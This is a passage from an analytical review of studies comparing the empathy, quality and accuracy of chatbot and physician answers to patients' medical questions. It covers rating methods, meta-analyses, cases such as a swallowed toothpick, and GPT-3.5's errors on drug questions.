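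The checks seem to have removed a much larger share of the people who were shown the "chatbot" label than of those shown the "physician" label. The final analysis included 476 people from the first group and 978 from the second. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each label, about 38% of the chatbot group and 79% of the physician group passed the checks. The introduction had just told participants about a forum called AskDocs, so many in the chatbot group may have missed the label and assumed that a doctor was answering. The paper doesn't report how many people started in each group, so unequal assignment could also explain the difference.

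This weakens the finding about labels. Random assignment makes groups comparable, but the people who noticed an unexpected "chatbot" label may differ from those who noticed an expected "physician" one, for example by being more attentive or more interested in AI. The estimate of 0.3 points could therefore be too high or too low.

The comparison between ChatGPT and the physicians is much more reliable. Under the "chatbot" label, 246 people had read an answer by ChatGPT and 230 had read one by a physician. Under the "physician" label, the numbers were 475 and 503. The checks removed similar numbers of people whether ChatGPT or a physician had written the answer, so they probably did not cause ChatGPT's lead.

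The reported size of that lead is also inconsistent. Ruben and colleagues give overall empathy means of 3.25 for ChatGPT and 2.60 for the physicians, the 0.65-point gap mentioned earlier. These cannot be averages of the four groups, because 3.25 is below both of ChatGPT's group means and 2.60 is above both of the physicians'. Weighting the groups by size gives about 3.53 and 2.50, a gap of 1.0. The paper's main text doesn't explain the mismatch.

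The reported effect size, d = 0.56, comes from the smaller gap. It also isn't comparable with the standardized difference of 1.9 for empathy in the 2023 study. Ruben and colleagues divided the average difference in scores between the two answers to each question by the spread of those differences, whereas the 1.9 uses the spread of the scores themselves. The gap in points is better for comparing the two studies.

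### What blinded assistants found in the wording

Ruben and colleagues also studied what readers were responding to. The 11 undergraduate research assistants who noticed the physicians' hurried tone coded the answers for 12 other features. They were not authors, did not know the study's aims, and heard nothing about chatbots during their training. Five or six of them coded each answer, rating the features from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present), and their ratings agreed closely.

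| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised or active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validating emotions or expressing concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
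| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Hurried or rushed tone | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |

These differences are further evidence that the 2023 graders were responding to something in the text. People with no stake in the result found that ChatGPT's answers did more to acknowledge what patients had written and how they felt. ChatGPT's lead over the physicians was largest in active listening and collaborative language, and fairly small in reassurance. ChatGPT rarely praised patients for seeking help, but the physicians did so even less.

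The coding depends partly on length, because the assistants were told to consider how often a feature appeared as well as how strongly, and an answer four times as long has more room for every feature. Even so, ChatGPT used no more jargon than the physicians and gave fewer direct orders, despite writing far more. The assistants may also have recognised ChatGPT's style without prompting, but they had no obvious reason to favour it.

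Ruben and colleagues then grouped the features and checked which groups predicted the public's empathy ratings. The groups explained 62% of the variation in ratings of the physicians' replies. These replies scored higher if they were warm and unhurried, or if they were structured and encouraged follow-up. For ChatGPT's answers, the groups explained only 22%, and the useful predictors were warmth and a combination of collaborative language and an unhurried tone. One likely reason for the lower figure is that ChatGPT's answers resembled one another, so there was less variation in wording to explain the ratings.

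### Patients as graders

Members of the public who imagine being patients are not actual patients. Mhairi Aitken objected that only professionals graded the answers in the 2023 study, and that perceptions of empathy may vary between groups of patients. Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that patients might judge empathy differently and react badly to answers from an AI.

The German study *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* had patients at a hospital in Ludwigshafen and at nearby practices grade the answers. In August 2023, the researchers asked GPT-4 to answer 100 questions from a public website where specialists answer patients, 20 from each of five fields such as pediatrics and general surgery. They told it to write as a physician, and deleted phrases that identified either source. Patients then scanned a code to open a set of ten questions, each with both answers. They rated each answer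 from one to five stars for empathy and usefulness. The question for usefulness was "Would the response to this question have helped you?"

The 64 patients completed 200 sets, giving 2,000 ratings of each source. Three specialists in each field, 15 in all, rated the same answers. The paper has six authors, so at least nine of the specialists came from outside the team.

| Mean empathy, scale of 1 to 5 | Chatbot | Physicians | Chatbot's lead |
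|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors, 2023 study | 3.65 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| German specialists | 4.49 | 3.07 | 1.42 |
| German patients | 4.18 | 2.70 | 1.48 |

The patients also found GPT-4's answers more useful, by 4.04 to 2.98. The leads in empathy were close to the one in the 2023 study, even though the questions, language, model and graders were all different. The patients saw the two answers together, as Ayers's graders had, which supports the idea that the gap in Ruben and colleagues' study was smaller partly because graders saw one answer at a time.

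The patients were a convenience sample. Each rated about three sets on average, so the 2,000 ratings represent far fewer independent opinions. The researchers did not ask anyone to guess the source. Patients who recognised the chatbot could also have been biased, though they had no stake in getting a paper published.

Patients and clinicians don't always rate answers the same way. Ruben and colleagues describe a small study of a rheumatology website in which 17 patients rated the chatbot's and the physicians' answers about equally, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's lower. In Bai's study of cancer consultations, by contrast, oncologists saw much more empathy in GPT-4's answers than patients did. Replacing the co-authors with patients could therefore raise or lower a chatbot's lead depending on the specialty, and the German result may not hold in every specialty.

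Patients were also poor judges of whether an answer was safe. Sixteen of GPT-4's 100 answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one specialist, usually for recommending too much or too little treatment or for explaining too little. Specialists rated these answers lower than the rest for usefulness (3.93 compared with 4.59) and for correctness, but patients rated them just as highly. Noticing some of the problems took specialist knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer. The website's own physicians did worse on safety, with 16.6% of their advice rated potentially harmful, compared with about 5% of GPT-4's.

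## What the empathy ratings measured

Clinicians, patients and members of the public have rated chatbots as more empathetic than physicians, but those ratings depend on what the researchers asked. The 2023 study used a single rating of "the empathy or bedside manner provided". Ayers and colleagues did not define empathy and acknowledged that they had not piloted or validated the measure. Researchers validate a scale by checking that it measures what it is supposed to, for instance by comparing it with an established questionnaire.

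The wording also combines empathy with bedside manner, which includes courtesy and a pleasant tone. A writer can be polite without thinking much about how the patient feels, so a grader could give a high score for politeness alone. Ayers and colleagues suggested that later studies look at parts of empathy separately, such as showing patients that the writer understands them.

A high empathy score could reflect sympathetic wording, a patient's sense of being understood, or the writer's actual concern. These often occur together in a consultation, but not always in a short text. ChatGPT's answer about the bleach began with "I'm sorry", which is clearly sympathetic wording. Only the person with the sore eye could report whether it made them feel understood, and the study did not involve the people who had posted the questions. Concern is even harder to judge from a text. A physician who answers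 strangers for free may care about them a great deal and still write "Not an emergency", and a chatbot can produce an apology whether or not it has anything like concern.

The 2023 study measured how empathetic the wording seemed to five clinicians. Patients may judge empathy differently. Ruben and colleagues cite research in which laypeople tended to define empathy by the overall quality of the relationship, while physicians put more weight on their own emotional experience. Bai and colleagues found that cancer patients saw little difference in empathy between GPT-4's explanations and the physicians', while oncologists saw a large one.

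Ruben and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) that asked the people who received the replies how heard they felt. They felt more heard by a chatbot's reply than by a human's when they didn't know who had written it, but the reverse was true when they knew.

### Whether graders rated empathy separately from quality

In the 2023 study, physicians' replies that scored well for quality also tended to score well for empathy. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.59 for physicians and 0.32 for ChatGPT, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ratings shared about 35% of their variation for physicians and 10% for ChatGPT, which are the squares of those correlations.

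One possible reason is the halo effect, in which one good impression raises the other scores. A grader who likes an answer's friendly opening may also judge its medical content more favorably, or vice versa. The procedure allowed this because the same grader picked the better answer and then rated both answers on both scales.

The link between quality and empathy could also be real. A physician with time to explain how to rinse an eye probably also has time for a kind word, and a clear explanation can itself be comforting. Longer physician replies scored higher on both scales, so differences in length would produce some correlation even without a halo effect.

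The correlation between quality and empathy scores was 0.59 for physicians and 0.32 for ChatGPT, and with 195 answers from each, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Part of the difference arises because ChatGPT's quality scores varied less, with a standard deviation of about 0.53 against 0.78 for physicians, as estimated from the published confidence intervals. A narrow range of scores weakens a correlation, and the standard correction for this raises ChatGPT's figure to about 0.44. ChatGPT may also have added sympathetic phrases regardless of the quality of its advice, which would weaken the correlation further.

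These correlations can't rule out the most important kind of halo effect, in which graders who liked ChatGPT's style in general raised nearly all of its quality and empathy scores by similar amounts. That would widen its lead over the physicians without changing the correlation between quality and empathy scores among its own answers.

Ruben's experiment with false labels shows that quality ratings can depend on who readers think wrote an answer, even when the text is the same. Readers rated ChatGPT's answers 3.94 for quality when they thought a chatbot had written them and 4.19 when they thought a physician had. Ratings of the physicians' replies rose from 3.10 to 3.22 with the same change in label. This isn't purely a halo effect, since it is reasonable to trust medical information more when it comes from a physician.

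The 2023 graders distinguished somewhat between quality and empathy. The physician's list of warning signs after a head injury scored 4.67 for quality but 2.33 for empathy. ChatGPT's answer about a possible cyst near the tailbone scored 4.00 for quality and 2.00 for empathy.

A better test would compare one grader's quality score with another grader's empathy score for the same answer. A correlation between those scores could reflect a real connection between quality and empathy, but it couldn't come from a halo effect in a single grader's scoring. The test would not rule out a halo effect shared by all the graders, such as a general liking for ChatGPT's style.

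### The exchange of letters

In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 11 September 2023, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi praised the study but questioned what it had shown about empathy. They argued that the physicians had written in the style of a social network, while ChatGPT had used its standard chat style. They thought the results might have been more comparable if the study team had told ChatGPT to respond like a Reddit user.

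They also argued that producing empathetic phrases is different from feeling empathy. A chatbot can learn from examples to imitate techniques that physicians can learn, such as reflecting back what a patient has told them. But in their view this doesn't mean that it feels, shares or even understands a patient's emotions, because "empathy requires more than syntactic skills". They accepted that chatbots could help clinicians write replies, and suggested that clinicians might learn empathy from other humans "through a machine's mediation".

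The journal's November issue carried another letter under the same title, by Cadiente, Chen and Pilkington (2023), and a reply from three of the study's authors, Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023).

Ayers and colleagues proposed that chatbots draft messages for clinicians to edit. A clinic would have no reason to ask for drafts in the style of a Reddit comment, so instructing the chatbot to write that way would make the test less relevant to that use. The Reddit argument is stronger against the paper's statement that physicians' responses were 41% less empathetic, which readers may take as a claim about physicians in general. Some of that gap may come from the customs of the forum.

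Reddit's style can't explain the whole gap, though, because chatbots also scored higher for empathy than the physicians on the German public website and the University of Pennsylvania clinicians who answered portal messages.

Ayers and colleagues never wrote that ChatGPT felt concern, so the argument about feeling doesn't contradict their study. It is still hard to dispute as a warning, because they described ChatGPT's responses as "more empathetic", which readers could easily take as a statement about ChatGPT rather than about the ratings. Likewise, the physicians' low scores don't show that they lacked concern.

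The disagreement about whether felt concern is necessary extended beyond the correspondence in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. *The hope and the hype of artificial intelligence for syncope management*, an article about the care of people who faint, argues that patients can feel heard and supported without their clinician or an AI experiencing any emotion. It cites the 2023 study as evidence that patients preferred the chatbot, but the graders were clinicians, so the study offers little support for an argument about what patients perceive.

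*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a philosophical analysis by Kreitmair that separates empathetic expression from mutual recognition and from the responsibilities of a clinical relationship. It also reports that Rubin and colleagues, in nine studies with 6,282 participants, found that people judged identical AI-written replies more empathetic and supportive when told that a human had written them. Those studies concerned emotional support, but Ruben's experiment found the same effect with medical answers. Readers apparently judge empathy partly by what they believe about the writer's concern, so Vannacci and colleagues were pointing to something that matters to readers but that blinded ratings of text can't measure.

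### Emotions coded sentence by sentence

Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) studied the wording of answers directly, without asking anyone how empathetic it seemed, in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*. They took 100 questions, ten from each of ten specialties, from iCliniq, a telehealth website where people can pay to consult verified physicians. In May 2025 they put the same questions to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any special instructions.

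Two authors then classified each sentence or phrase as neutral or as expressing anger, compassion, fear, guilt, hope or sadness. They ranked the categories in each answer by how much of the text each took up. Their codebook gives the physician's reply about bleach from the 2023 study as an example of neutral text. Its broad definition of compassion includes an offer to help find a nearby dermatology clinic.

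| Per 100 answers | Physicians | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 194 | 477 | 889 |
| Neutral text ranked first | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Compassion ranked second | 57 | 80 | 51 |
| Compassion ranked third | 17 | 20 | 31 |
| Neutral text only | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Nearly all the answers were mostly factual. The one exception from each chatbot urged the person to get immediate medical attention. (The abstract classifies these two answers as mainly angry, but the results describe them as mainly fearful, which fits their content better.)

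Burns and colleagues concluded that chatbots and physicians did not differ significantly in the proportion of compassionate content, but expressed compassion differently. The physicians often used stock phrases such as "I understand your concern". The chatbots were more likely to name a feeling, for example by telling a patient that it was understandable to feel lost and frustrated. They usually put such statements at the beginning and end of an answer.

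The examples support the point about wording, but the counts don't support the conclusion that compassion was equally common. Together, the second and third ranks put compassion among the top three categories in all 100 of ChatGPT's answers, 82 of Gemini's and 74 of the physicians'. The paper gives an odds ratio of 1.27 for compassion ranking second in ChatGPT's answers, with a P value of .18. This appears to be just the ratio of two counts. Using 71 ChatGPT answers and 56 physician replies, which are plausible numbers after the team's exclusions, reproduces both the ratio and its standard error. An ordinary comparison of 80 in 100 with 57 in 100 gives a P value below .001.

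Even so, the ranks don't show how much of an answer was compassionate. A single kind sentence can put compassion second in an otherwise neutral reply, and a longer answer has more room for such a sentence. The coders agreed well (a kappa of 0.81 to 0.86), but only after two rounds of joint review. They may also have recognised the chatbots' answers, particularly when one ran to 900 words.

No one rated how empathetic these answers seemed, so the study can't show which phrases would have raised a score. It suggests that counting sympathetic sentences could miss much of what readers respond to. "I hope this helps" and a sentence about the patient's particular worry both count as compassion, but they probably affect the patient differently.

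### What the pooled studies found

Howcroft and colleagues found 15 studies published up to November 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and health care workers using real patients' questions or messages. At least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the health care workers in 13 of them, and the workers did better in the other two, both in dermatology.

The team combined 13 studies in a meta-analysis, which averages results across studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Because the studies used different scales, the team converted each gap in empathy ratings to a standardized mean difference. The pooled difference was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). The team calculated that a randomly chosen chatbot answer would have a 73% chance of scoring higher for empathy than a randomly chosen human one.

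The researchers had asked their raters about rather different things.

| Human answers came from | What raters judged | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff answering complaints | Empathy | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) |
| Reddit physicians (2023 study) | Empathy or bedside manner | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) |
| Physicians on a German website | How empathetic or friendly | 1.44 (1.13 to 1.76) |
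| Physicians explaining laboratory results | Level of empathy | 1.44 (1.12 to 1.75) |
| Thyroid surgeons | Compassion | 1.42 (0.85 to 1.99) |
| Mental health professionals | Empathic concern | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.21) |
| Breast reconstruction clinicians | Empathy | 0.83 (−0.09 to 1.75) |
| Physicians answering autism questions | Respect, communication, compassion and emotional connection | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.99) |
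| Hospital reception nurses | Consideration for the patient's perspective | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) |
| Internal medicine staff | Whether empathy made a reply useful | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.80) |
| Lupus specialists | Understanding and care for concerns | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) |
| Neurologists | A ten-item empathy questionnaire | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Dermatologists | Level of empathy | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) |

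Howcroft and colleagues contradict themselves about whether they included the laboratory and dermatology studies in their pooled estimate. Both were apparently included, because pooling all 13 estimates in the table gives the published 0.87. They excluded the other dermatology study, which counted empathetic statements in live chats, for lack of data. In that study, the dermatologists made more empathetic statements overall than Google's Med-PaLM 2, but the model made more that counted as compassion.

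The 2023 result is the second largest of the 13. Leaving it out lowers the pooled difference to about 0.77, so the chatbots' average lead doesn't depend on the Reddit comparison.

The results behind that average varied widely. Howcroft and colleagues put I², the share of the variation between results that chance can't explain, at 97%. The interval of 0.54 to 1.20 applies only to the average across studies. A rough calculation from the 13 estimates suggests that the true difference in another study of this kind could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 2.2.

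In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) reported a similar pooled difference of 1.02 (95% interval 0.44 to 1.60). They pooled only four studies. At least three of these (on autism, multiple sclerosis and the German website) were also in Howcroft's meta-analysis, so the two results are not independent.

Richter and colleagues are unclear about which study was their fourth. One passage lists the 2023 study and another lists the bowel disease study, which found almost no difference in empathy. Howcroft's team calculated empathy differences of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 for the three shared studies, an average of 0.80. Adding the bowel disease study should bring the pooled figure well below 1.02, while adding the 2023 study would bring it to about 1.1. Richter and colleagues may have calculated the differences another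 way, but they also gave the bowel disease study's quality scores as its empathy scores, so their figure adds little to Howcroft's.

### Why pooling doesn't fix the measure

Howcroft and colleagues judged nine of the 15 studies they reviewed to be at moderate risk of bias and six at serious risk, using ROBINS-I, a standard tool for studies that don't randomly assign treatments. In seven studies, the researchers selected the patients' questions, which could have favoured one side. Four studies used Reddit. In two of the studies at serious risk, a human expert checked the chatbot's replies and blocked unsafe ones, so the scores did not reflect the chatbot alone.

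Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy. In all 15, the people rating empathy were observers rather than the patients who had asked the questions, though some observers had the same disease as those patients.

Richter and colleagues thought the ten studies they reviewed were too varied for a formal risk-of-bias tool. They described the overall quality as moderate and noted that several teams had treated repeated ratings of the same question as independent.

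Pooling studies reduces random error and can partly cancel flaws that push results in different directions, but it can't remove a flaw that all the studies share. If 13 equally precise studies each miss the true value by a random amount, their average will typically miss by about a quarter as much as a single study. But if raters in every study mistake length for warmth, and this adds 0.4 to the chatbot's lead each time, the average will also be 0.4 too high. Adding more studies with the same flaw will only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

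For empathy, the differences between the studies are more informative than the average. The only validated measure in these studies was the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) scale, which 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis used to rate written answers. It has ten items on matters such as listening and understanding, and total scores range from 10 to 50. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than the neurologists, about 3% of the scale's range. In the 2023 study, the gap was 1.50 points, or 38% of the range of the scale used there.

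The CARE scale, the most carefully developed measure, produced the smallest lead for a chatbot in the set. This isn't enough to conclude that a proper scale nearly eliminates the lead, because the result comes from a single study with different questions, physicians and raters. The scale is also meant for rating one-to-one consultations, so its validation may not carry over to people reading a written answer.

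The relationship between clinician and patient may also matter. Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. The chatbot led by 0.48 in the internal medicine study and trailed by 0.99 in the dermatology study. Both results are well below the average, but two studies are too few to show that the relationship was the reason.

A more recent study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, looked at a much harder kind of message, explanations about end-of-life decisions in intensive care. Thirty health professionals gave similar empathy ratings to explanations written by AI alone and by physicians alone, with 42% and 43% of scores, respectively, at 4 or higher. For AI drafts revised by physicians, the figure was 85%. The study used invented scenarios at a single hospital, and its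 raters were also observers, so it doesn't show how a grieving family would have felt reading any of these explanations.

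## Quality ratings and medical accuracy

ChatGPT's higher quality ratings in the 2023 study don't show that its answers were more medically accurate than the physicians'. The graders rated "the quality of information provided" as a single item, and nobody checked the answers separately for errors or invented facts. Ayers and colleagues acknowledged this and added that the graders had considered accuracy as part of both quality and their overall preference. GPT-3.5 made serious mistakes when another team gave it harder questions, but current models are much more accurate.

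A grader could give an answer a high quality rating because it was correct, thorough or easy to follow. James Davenport, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, noted that the paper mentions no further explanation of what the graders should count as quality. Two other experts quoted there, Nello Cristianini and Mhairi Aitken, mistakenly described the graders as having assessed "accuracy", which is a stronger claim than the study supports.

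The graders also had no confirmed diagnoses to check the answers against, because the study didn't follow up the people who had posted the questions. One poster had pain, swelling and a little bleeding near the tailbone. The physician suggested an infected pilonidal cyst, a pocket that forms under the skin there. ChatGPT listed hemorrhoids, a fissure, infection, an abscess, cancer and inflammatory bowel disease, but not a pilonidal cyst. Its answer scored 4.00 for quality and the physician's scored 3.00. Both answers told the poster to get examined, but if the physician was right, the higher-rated one left out the correct diagnosis.

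### The swallowed toothpick

Another poster had swallowed a toothpick and asked about the risk of dying. The physician replied that after two to six hours the toothpick had probably reached the intestines, where it would be hard to retrieve, and that many people swallow toothpicks and even razor blades without trouble. The physician advised the poster to go to an emergency room if a stomach ache developed and to mention the toothpick.

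ChatGPT wrote that serious harm was highly unlikely. Wood isn't poisonous, it explained, and although a toothpick can get stuck in the throat or puncture the digestive tract, this was unlikely with "a dull, cooked toothpick that is only 2 cm long". The description of the toothpick presumably came from the original post, which the paper only summarises. ChatGPT advised contacting a health care provider about pain, vomiting or trouble swallowing, and said that without such symptoms it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed through the digestive system.

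All three graders preferred ChatGPT's answer, rating its quality 4.67 on average, compared with 3.33 for the physician's. Davenport thought the physician's answer was more accurate because it said only that the toothpick had probably moved into the intestines, while ChatGPT's answer treated a lack of symptoms as a sign that the toothpick was gone.

*Removal of foreign bodies in the upper gastrointestinal tract in adults*, a guideline from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, supports Davenport on that point. According to the guideline, most people have no symptoms once an object has passed the esophagus, and the object usually takes another four to six days to leave the body. Someone who feels fine a few hours after swallowing a toothpick therefore almost certainly still has it inside them.

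A toothpick can even do damage without causing symptoms. *Needle in a Radiologic Haystack* (Warren, Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes a 25-year-old man who drank water with a toothpick in his mouth and then noticed it was missing. He had no pain, and his X-rays, blood tests and CT scan were normal. The next day, doctors used an endoscope and found a 4 to 5 cm toothpick that had pierced the wall of his duodenum, the first part of the small intestine.

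That case also casts doubt on part of the physician's answer. The toothpick had reached the intestine, as the physician on Reddit said it would, but doctors could still remove it with an endoscope. *Clinical features and endoscopic management of sharp wooden object ingestions* (Chen, Chipkin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 479 published cases, 92.5% of them involving toothpicks. In the only three cases where doctors found the object in the digestive tract within a day, it was still in the stomach. Three cases are weak evidence, but telling someone that a toothpick is already hard to reach could discourage them from seeking help when it is easiest to remove.

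Both answers were too reassuring about swallowing a pointed toothpick. Most sharp objects in the stomach pass without incident, but the European guideline puts the risk of complications at up to 35% and recommends removing them within 24 hours. Chen, Chipkin and colleagues recommend a CT scan for anyone who may have swallowed a sharp wooden object, followed by endoscopy if the scan doesn't show it, whether or not the person has symptoms.

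Their review found perforations in 87.5% of cases and deaths in 5.0%, but those figures greatly overstate the danger to the poster because doctors rarely publish cases in which a swallowed toothpick passes uneventfully. Most of the patients also did not know they had swallowed anything. None of the 44 who did know when they first saw a doctor died.

If the toothpick really was short and blunt, reassurance was more reasonable. The European guideline recommends observation for people without symptoms who have swallowed small, blunt objects, if they know the signs of a perforation and check their stools for the object. But small size alone does not make a toothpick safe. In *Case report and literature review*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2024) mention a 2 cm toothpick that went through the back wall of the stomach, and found that toothpicks can keep their sharp tips in the gut.

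Only ChatGPT's answer explained how a toothpick can cause injury, and only the physician's advised telling the emergency room about the toothpick, which is useful because wood rarely shows up on an X-ray. But ChatGPT's answer also contained the most misleading sentence in either, about assuming that the toothpick had passed, and it still got 14 of a possible 15 points for quality. The graders may have missed the error, or noticed it and thought the rest of the answer made up for it.

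Clinicians can miss errors in a convincing answer, so their approval is an imperfect check on accuracy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without help from a language model. The help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. ChatGPT's answers in the 2023 study had no citations, so these figures don't apply to them directly.

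### The head injury

The exchange about the runner's head injury shows the opposite pattern. All three graders preferred ChatGPT's answer, but the physician's scored higher for quality, averaging 4.67 against 4.33. The totals differ by only one point, 14 against 13, but at least one grader must have rated the physician's information higher while preferring ChatGPT's answer.

The runner had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The two answers overlapped a good deal, and each included eight warning signs. The physician's list included vomiting, confusion, a stiff neck and weakness in the limbs. ChatGPT's list left out confusion and limb weakness but added seizures, slurred speech and clear fluid from the nose or ears. ChatGPT's answer also included common concussion symptoms, a warning that they can take days to appear and advice against activities that could injure the head again.

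ChatGPT's much higher empathy score is the obvious explanation for the graders' preference, though the extra detail may also have influenced them. Either way, the 78.6% preference rate is an even poorer measure of accuracy than the quality scores.

### When graders rate accuracy separately

In their study of cancer questions from the same forum, Chen and colleagues asked specialists to rate medical accuracy separately. The physicians' replies averaged 3.16 out of 5 and GPT-3.5's answers averaged 3.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 (3.57) and Claude (3.55) scored significantly higher than the physicians.

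GPT-3.5's lead was about twice as large for completeness (0.32 points) as for accuracy (0.15). If the 2023 graders judged answers in a similar way, much of ChatGPT's lead in quality probably came from giving more complete answers. The accuracy scores are the specialists' impressions, because Chen's team did not check the answers against a list of correct facts.

### Drug questions at a German hospital

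GPT-3.5 did far worse in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the 2025 study from Hannover by Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues. Hannover Medical School's drug information centre advises doctors on difficult medication questions. Physicians and pharmacists draft each answer, and a senior physician must approve it before it goes out. The researchers took 70 consecutive questions from June to October 2023 and put each one to GPT-3.5 in the original German, in a fresh session and without further instructions.

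Physicians sent 68 of the 70 questions, and medical students sent the other two. All but two of the questions were about a particular patient. More than half involved the combined effects of several drugs, and nearly half asked whether a drug was suitable for the patient.

Three physicians graded the answers in unlabelled pairs. Two were residents, with one and four years' experience, and the third was a clinical pharmacology specialist with 23 years' experience. They used the 2023 study's five-point quality scale, but with a written definition of quality. A good answer had to rest on sound, current evidence, cover the critical points without padding, state any uncertainty, weigh risks against benefits and fit the patient. Unlike the 2023 graders, they also recorded whether each answer contained "factually wrong information".

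| | Grader with 1 year's experience | Grader with 4 years' | Grader with 23 years' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median quality, physicians | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Median quality, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 69 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Physicians' answers with a factual error | 4 (5.7%) | 5 (7.1%) | 12 (17.1%) |
| GPT-3.5's answers with a factual error | 32 (45.7%) | 23 (32.9%) | 39 (55.7%) |
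| Median quality of language, physicians | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Median quality of language, GPT-3.5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Recognised GPT-3.5's answer | 69 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |

GPT-3.5's answer won only three of 210 votes (1.4%), compared with 78.6% in the 2023 study. Its answers were again much longer than the physicians', with a median of 186 words against 77. The main problem with GPT-3.5's answers was their errors. The ratings for language were closer than those for information, and the language ratings from the grader with four years' experience showed no significant difference.

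Two colleagues who had not graded the answers picked out the most important errors, one searching the physicians' answers and the other GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 described tazobactam, which is given with an antibiotic, as a sedative and warned that it might interact with a strong painkiller. It also called Actrapid, a brand of insulin, a painkiller. A doctor who believed this could have lowered a patient's blood sugar dangerously while leaving their pain untreated. GPT-3.5 also recommended monitoring newer blood thinners with a test that works only for an older type.

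The physicians' worst errors were omissions. They failed to mention the bleeding risk of taking aspirin with another drug that prevents clots, a blood pressure drug as a possible cause of a patient's depression, and the danger of high potassium from another drug combination. The researchers judged these much less serious than GPT-3.5's errors. The comparison was subjective because the two colleagues knew whose answers they were reading and nobody scored potential harm systematically.

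#### How far the graders agreed

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.94 for preference, 0.79 for quality, 0.49 for factual errors and −0.16 for language.

The alpha for preference depends on how the votes are coded. If each vote is coded as "physician" or "chatbot", alpha is about 0, as kappa can be when nearly all the votes go one way. If each vote is instead coded as "response A" or "response B", in the random order the graders saw, three dissenting votes on three different questions give 0.943, exactly the published value. The second coding is the sensible one here, and it shows that the graders picked the same answers.

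The low agreement on factual errors matters more. Physician graders reading the same answers often disagreed about whether they contained a mistake, partly because they sometimes counted an omission as an error. The specialist found the most errors in both the GPT-3.5 and the physician answers. GPT-3.5's exact error rate is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it made more errors than the physicians, because even the lowest count for GPT-3.5 (23) was nearly twice the highest count for the physicians (12).

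#### Why the result differs from the one on Reddit

Both studies used GPT-3.5, the same quality scale and chatbot answers of roughly similar length, but the questions and the human answers were very different. On Reddit, members of the public asked whether a symptom was worrying, and general advice to see a doctor was often a good answer. In Hannover, doctors who already knew the basics asked about a particular patient's drugs, so general advice was of little use to them. The Hannover team suggested that ChatGPT might answer laypeople's questions adequately but perform poorly at a professional level.

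The physicians' answers were also much stronger. The centre's staff were employed to answer questions, typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on each, and had a senior colleague check the result. A volunteer on r/AskDocs might spend a minute or two. In the handbook comparison by Yan's team, careful human answers eliminated GPT-3.5's lead, but its own quality score hardly changed. In Hannover, GPT-3.5's score fell too, from an average of 4.13 in the 2023 study to a median of 2. Comparison with better human answers could have lowered its score, but it can't explain the factual errors.

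Some of the test conditions probably put GPT-3.5 at a disadvantage. OpenAI had trained it mostly on English text, the doctors' abbreviations were left unexplained, and some of the messages contained no clear question. The graders may also have scored it lower because of bias against AI.

Results also differ between studies that used the same type of question. The Hannover paper cites a Danish study by Helgestad and colleagues, in which clinicians had also sent questions to a hospital drug service. Graders rated GPT-3.5's answers as good as or better than the physicians' for 39 of 49 questions, and GPT-4's for 48 of 49. Those graders were neither blinded nor independent, so the result is weak evidence, but it is far from 1.4%. The paper also cites a German study by Morath and colleagues, whose results are closer to its own. In that study, 38% of ChatGPT's answers to 50 drug questions contained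 false information, and 26% carried a high risk of severe harm.

### How accurate newer models are

GPT-3.5's errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of current chatbots. The clearest evidence of the change comes from *HealthBench*, a test OpenAI released in 2025. It scores replies in 5,000 realistic health conversations against 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. OpenAI reported scores of 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32.0% for GPT-4o (2024), and 59.8% for o3 (2025). On a subset of especially hard conversations, GPT-4o scored 0% and o3 scored 31.6%.

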